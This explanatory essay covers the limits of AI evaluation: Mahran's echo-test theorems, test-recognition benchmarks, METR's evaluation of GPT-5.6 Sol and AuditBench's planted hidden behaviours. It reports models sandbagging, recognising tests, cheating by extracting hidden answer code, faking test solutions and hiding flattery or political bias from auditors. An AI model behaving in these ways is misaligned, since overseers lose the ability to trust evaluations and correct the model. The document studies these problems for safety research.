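More tests may not help if the evaluator cannot tell good answers from bad ones. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) uses the partition model to represent both the evaluator and the system it tests. Each has its own way of dividing the possible inputs into cells, and cannot tell apart inputs in the same cell. The system therefore has to give the same reply to every input in one of its cells.

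In Mahran's main example, each input is a worked solution to a problem. Its reasoning is either valid or flawed, and its final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible inputs. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it divides the inputs into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution.

Mahran's theory is built around the echo test. The evaluator sends the system an input and accepts any reply that it cannot distinguish from that input. In the example, the system passes if it returns a solution with the same final answer. Two theorems describe who can pass:

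- Detection from below: if the system cannot tell apart two inputs that the evaluator can, it must fail on at least one of them, provided that the evaluator tries both. For example, a system that misreads 8 as 3 gives the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8, and that reply cannot match both.
- Emulation from above: if the system can tell apart every two inputs that the evaluator can, then some way of replying would pass every test that the evaluator can grade, as long as each input has an acceptable reply. Some way of replying would also match, on every input, a system that draws only the evaluator's distinctions.

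So no test this evaluator can grade establishes more about the system's distinctions than the echo test does. A system that passes the echo test on every input must draw all of the evaluator's distinctions, and any system that draws them all can also pass the other tests.

Passing a test therefore shows that a system can distinguish at least what the test requires, but never that it can distinguish nothing more. Suppose one system reads both the reasoning and the answer, and another reads only the answer. Both can pass with identical replies. The evaluator learns that each can distinguish the ten answers, but not whether either can spot flawed reasoning. Asking harder questions would not change this, because the limit is in what the evaluator reads.

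The floor may also be low. A system has to distinguish two questions to give each its own correct answer, but it may distinguish them and still get both wrong. A program that returns its input unchanged would pass every echo test without being able to solve anything. Language models can copy text too, so the echo test is more useful for proving theorems than for examining a real model.

Failure can also be misleading, since a capable system may not be trying to pass. An evaluator that took every failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment would accuse systems that were really weak and clear any system that exactly matched the evaluator's own level. Mahran recommends that designers of methods for detecting concealment also try them on systems known to be weak.

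### Self-reports, probes and second evaluators

Asking a system what it cannot do does not reveal its blind spots. If it cannot tell two inputs apart, it will give the same report about each. It may be able to list the tasks it has failed, but not the distinctions it has never drawn. If a system chooses its reports strategically, a test can refute a false claim that it can tell two inputs apart, but no behavioural test can refute its claim that it cannot.

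A probe of a model's internal activity has a similar limit. If it gives different readings for two inputs, the model represents them differently. But a probe can also give the same reading for two different representations, so matching readings prove that the representations are the same only if the probe preserves every difference in the activity it reads.

A second evaluator helps if it can tell apart two inputs that the first cannot. In Mahran's example, an evaluator that reads only the reasoning sorts the solutions into two groups, but together with the first evaluator it can distinguish all 20. An exact copy of the first evaluator would add nothing. A less capable evaluator with a different blind spot may therefore be more useful than an excellent one with the same blind spot. However, even the combined evaluator cannot establish an upper limit on a system's ability, because a system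 that can detect flawed reasoning but replies as though it cannot will fail on the flawed solutions, just as a system that cannot detect the flaws would.

### How much the assumptions matter

Mahran assumes that a system has no memory between tests, so that the same input always gets the same reply. Many AI agents keep notes or remember earlier conversations, so the theorems as stated do not apply to them. Random replies are easier to deal with. A system that misses a distinction has at most a one in four chance of passing both of the relevant tests by luck. If the evaluator repeats each test ten times, the chance of passing them all falls below one in a million.

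Detection from below also requires the evaluator to try both of the inputs that the system confuses. The evaluator can be sure of doing that only by trying every input, which is impossible when the system is a language model. In practice, even the floor covers only the inputs that the evaluator has tried.

The claim that concealment can be undetectable depends on exact imitation. If two systems give the same output for every input, no test of their outputs can tell them apart. If the imitation is imperfect, an evaluator can detect the difference by testing an input on which it can tell their replies apart. But the evaluator then learns only that the tested system is not the one it resembles. Some honest system would behave exactly as the tested system does, so behaviour is evidence of concealment only if we assume something about how honest systems behave.

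If a system with a hidden ability behaved exactly like one without it on every input, the ability would also be harmless as long as the system stayed the same. If a frozen model gives no working instructions for a weapon in response to any prompt, nobody can get such instructions from it, even if it has the ability to write them. The danger is that the model behaves differently on prompts the evaluator did not try, or that someone later modifies it. Mahran's theorems show that behavioural tests cannot prove that a model is unable to do something. Tests can support the separate claim that it will not do it, as far as sampling allows, because that claim is about outputs.

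The theorems prove that a suitable way of replying exists, but not that a real system could compute it. To imitate a weaker system exactly, a model would have to work out how that system would answer each question, which might be much harder than answering the question itself. Mahran accepts this limit. The theorems show that passing a test does not logically rule out a hidden ability, but they don't show how likely one is.

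An overseer that has the weights can also alter the model and test the result. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of language models. Models performing at full capability got steadily worse, while many that had been instructed to underperform got better. For these models, the improvement was statistically significant in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. These results do not contradict the theorems, because a model with altered weights is a different system.

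### Do models recognise tests?

A system that can recognise a test could behave well during tests and not otherwise. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models recognise tests. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of ordinary use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

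The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored highest with their newest model, and Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89. Recognition is therefore well above chance and seems to be improving, but is still far from perfect.

The exact scores depend on how researchers measure them. Using the same questions for every model can understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. Some models' conversations also looked more test-like than others', and which model produced a conversation explained 11 per cent of the variation in ratings. The ordinary conversations came mostly from public collections, which may not resemble any company's real traffic.

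Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked, which does not show that models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Other research they cite comes closer to showing this. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. In 2026 it reported that OpenAI's o3 had developed similar reasoning from training aimed only at improving capabilities. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which altering models' internal representations of being in a test changed their safety-relevant behaviour.

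A model's ability to recognise tests could create the gap between tests and use that Srivastava describes. Suppose a model behaves badly whenever it classifies a conversation as ordinary use. Then ε is the share of tests that it misclassifies, and δ is the share of ordinary conversations that it classifies correctly. If it misclassifies one test in 20, an evaluator that runs 1,000 tests will see about 50 failures, so imperfect recognition gives evaluators some protection. This protection would be weaker against a model that behaved badly only when it was almost certain that it was not being tested, although such a model would also behave badly less often. The scores that Li and colleagues report do not show how often a model would make mistakes if it were that cautious.

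### One model with three time horizons

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task does not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

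| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR does not consider any of these three estimates of ability robust. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure may understate its ability. Counting every cheat as a success credits the model with tasks it may be unable to solve. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

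Repeating the same tests would narrow the confidence intervals but would not make the three estimates agree, because they measure different things. All three also depend on METR noticing the cheating. If an evaluator cannot tell a cheat from an honest solution, it will count the cheat as a success under any of these rules. This is a practical example of Mahran's point that an evaluator's ability to tell cases apart limits what it can certify.

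METR still concluded that the model's abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

The evaluation also mentions cheating, concealed misbehaviour and other incidents that OpenAI had found in its own use of the model. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these problems, because this suggested that the company would also notice worse ones. But METR says it might become more worried if a future model showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Because a clean record and a bad one can both cause concern, METR says someone has to check whether the monitoring would have caught the misbehaviour, which requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An ordinary evaluation before release does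 not provide that access.

METR adds that readers should not treat its evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

### Auditors who look for a known secret

Researchers can estimate how often an audit would reveal a hidden property by planting one and seeing whether auditors find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

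The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Audits that used only ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool had a helper model write many varied prompts for the auditor, which raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

Tools that used the model's internal activity did less well. On the group of models easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool, which altered the model's activity to make it more honest, reduced the overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads.

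Access to a model's internals can still help in some cases. One group of models argued against regulating AI when users discussed specific laws. With conversation alone, the auditor discovered this in one of 16 attempts. When it also had a tool that breaks the model's activity into interpretable features, it succeeded in eight. Another model faked its solutions to programming tests. The same tool identified features connected with programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. An auditor may therefore fail to think of the right hypothesis even when a tool provides the relevant evidence.

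Human auditors have had mixed results. In 2025, Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model, and three of four teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In a study by Taylor and colleagues that same year, auditors with access only to the models' outputs could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

These success rates are hard to apply to a new model. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the study does not measure how often the auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training. The average success rate was also 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to audit and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, and nobody knows which group future models will resemble.

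### Does oversight need knowledge?

Developers increasingly use evaluations as evidence in safety cases, which come from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

This definition does not require anyone to know the system is safe. People can know only what is true, so if the system turns out to be unsafe, nobody knew it was safe. But the people who approved it may still have had a well-supported argument and made a reasonable decision. "Acceptably safe" is also a weaker claim than "never fails", and 3 million tests without a failure may be enough to support it.

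One objection is that people can be confident for bad reasons. A developer may become more confident in a model after it passes 1,000 safety tests that it can easily recognise as tests, but a model that behaved well only in tests would have passed them too.

A safety case can answer this objection without establishing knowledge if its evidence would probably have been different had the system been unsafe. Random tests provide such evidence about the failure rate when the model cannot distinguish them from ordinary use. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report, alongside their results, how recognisable the tests are. Mahran argues that a safety case has to assume the model is cooperating if it relies only on behaviour to show that the model lacks an ability. If the developer states this assumption openly, others can challenge it, for example by retraining the model to see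 whether the ability appears.

Even an audit that often misses harmful behaviours can provide useful evidence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden harmful behaviour, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit detects such behaviours 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 4.5 per cent. If it detects them only 22 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. A second audit that also found nothing would reduce the chance further, but by less if both audits were likely to miss the same behaviours.

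How much confidence an overseer needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. A thousand failures in a billion uses may be acceptable if each one is a wrong date in a summary, but not if each could kill someone. Suppose the overseer wants at most 0.01 expected deadly failures in a billion uses. The failure rate must be no higher than one in 100 billion, and the overseer would need about 300 billion random tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it is. No developer is likely to run that many tests under realistic conditions. A safety case for such a system would have to rely mainly on something else, such as a proof that a filter blocks the dangerous output, together with good evidence that the filter is running and that nobody can bypass it.
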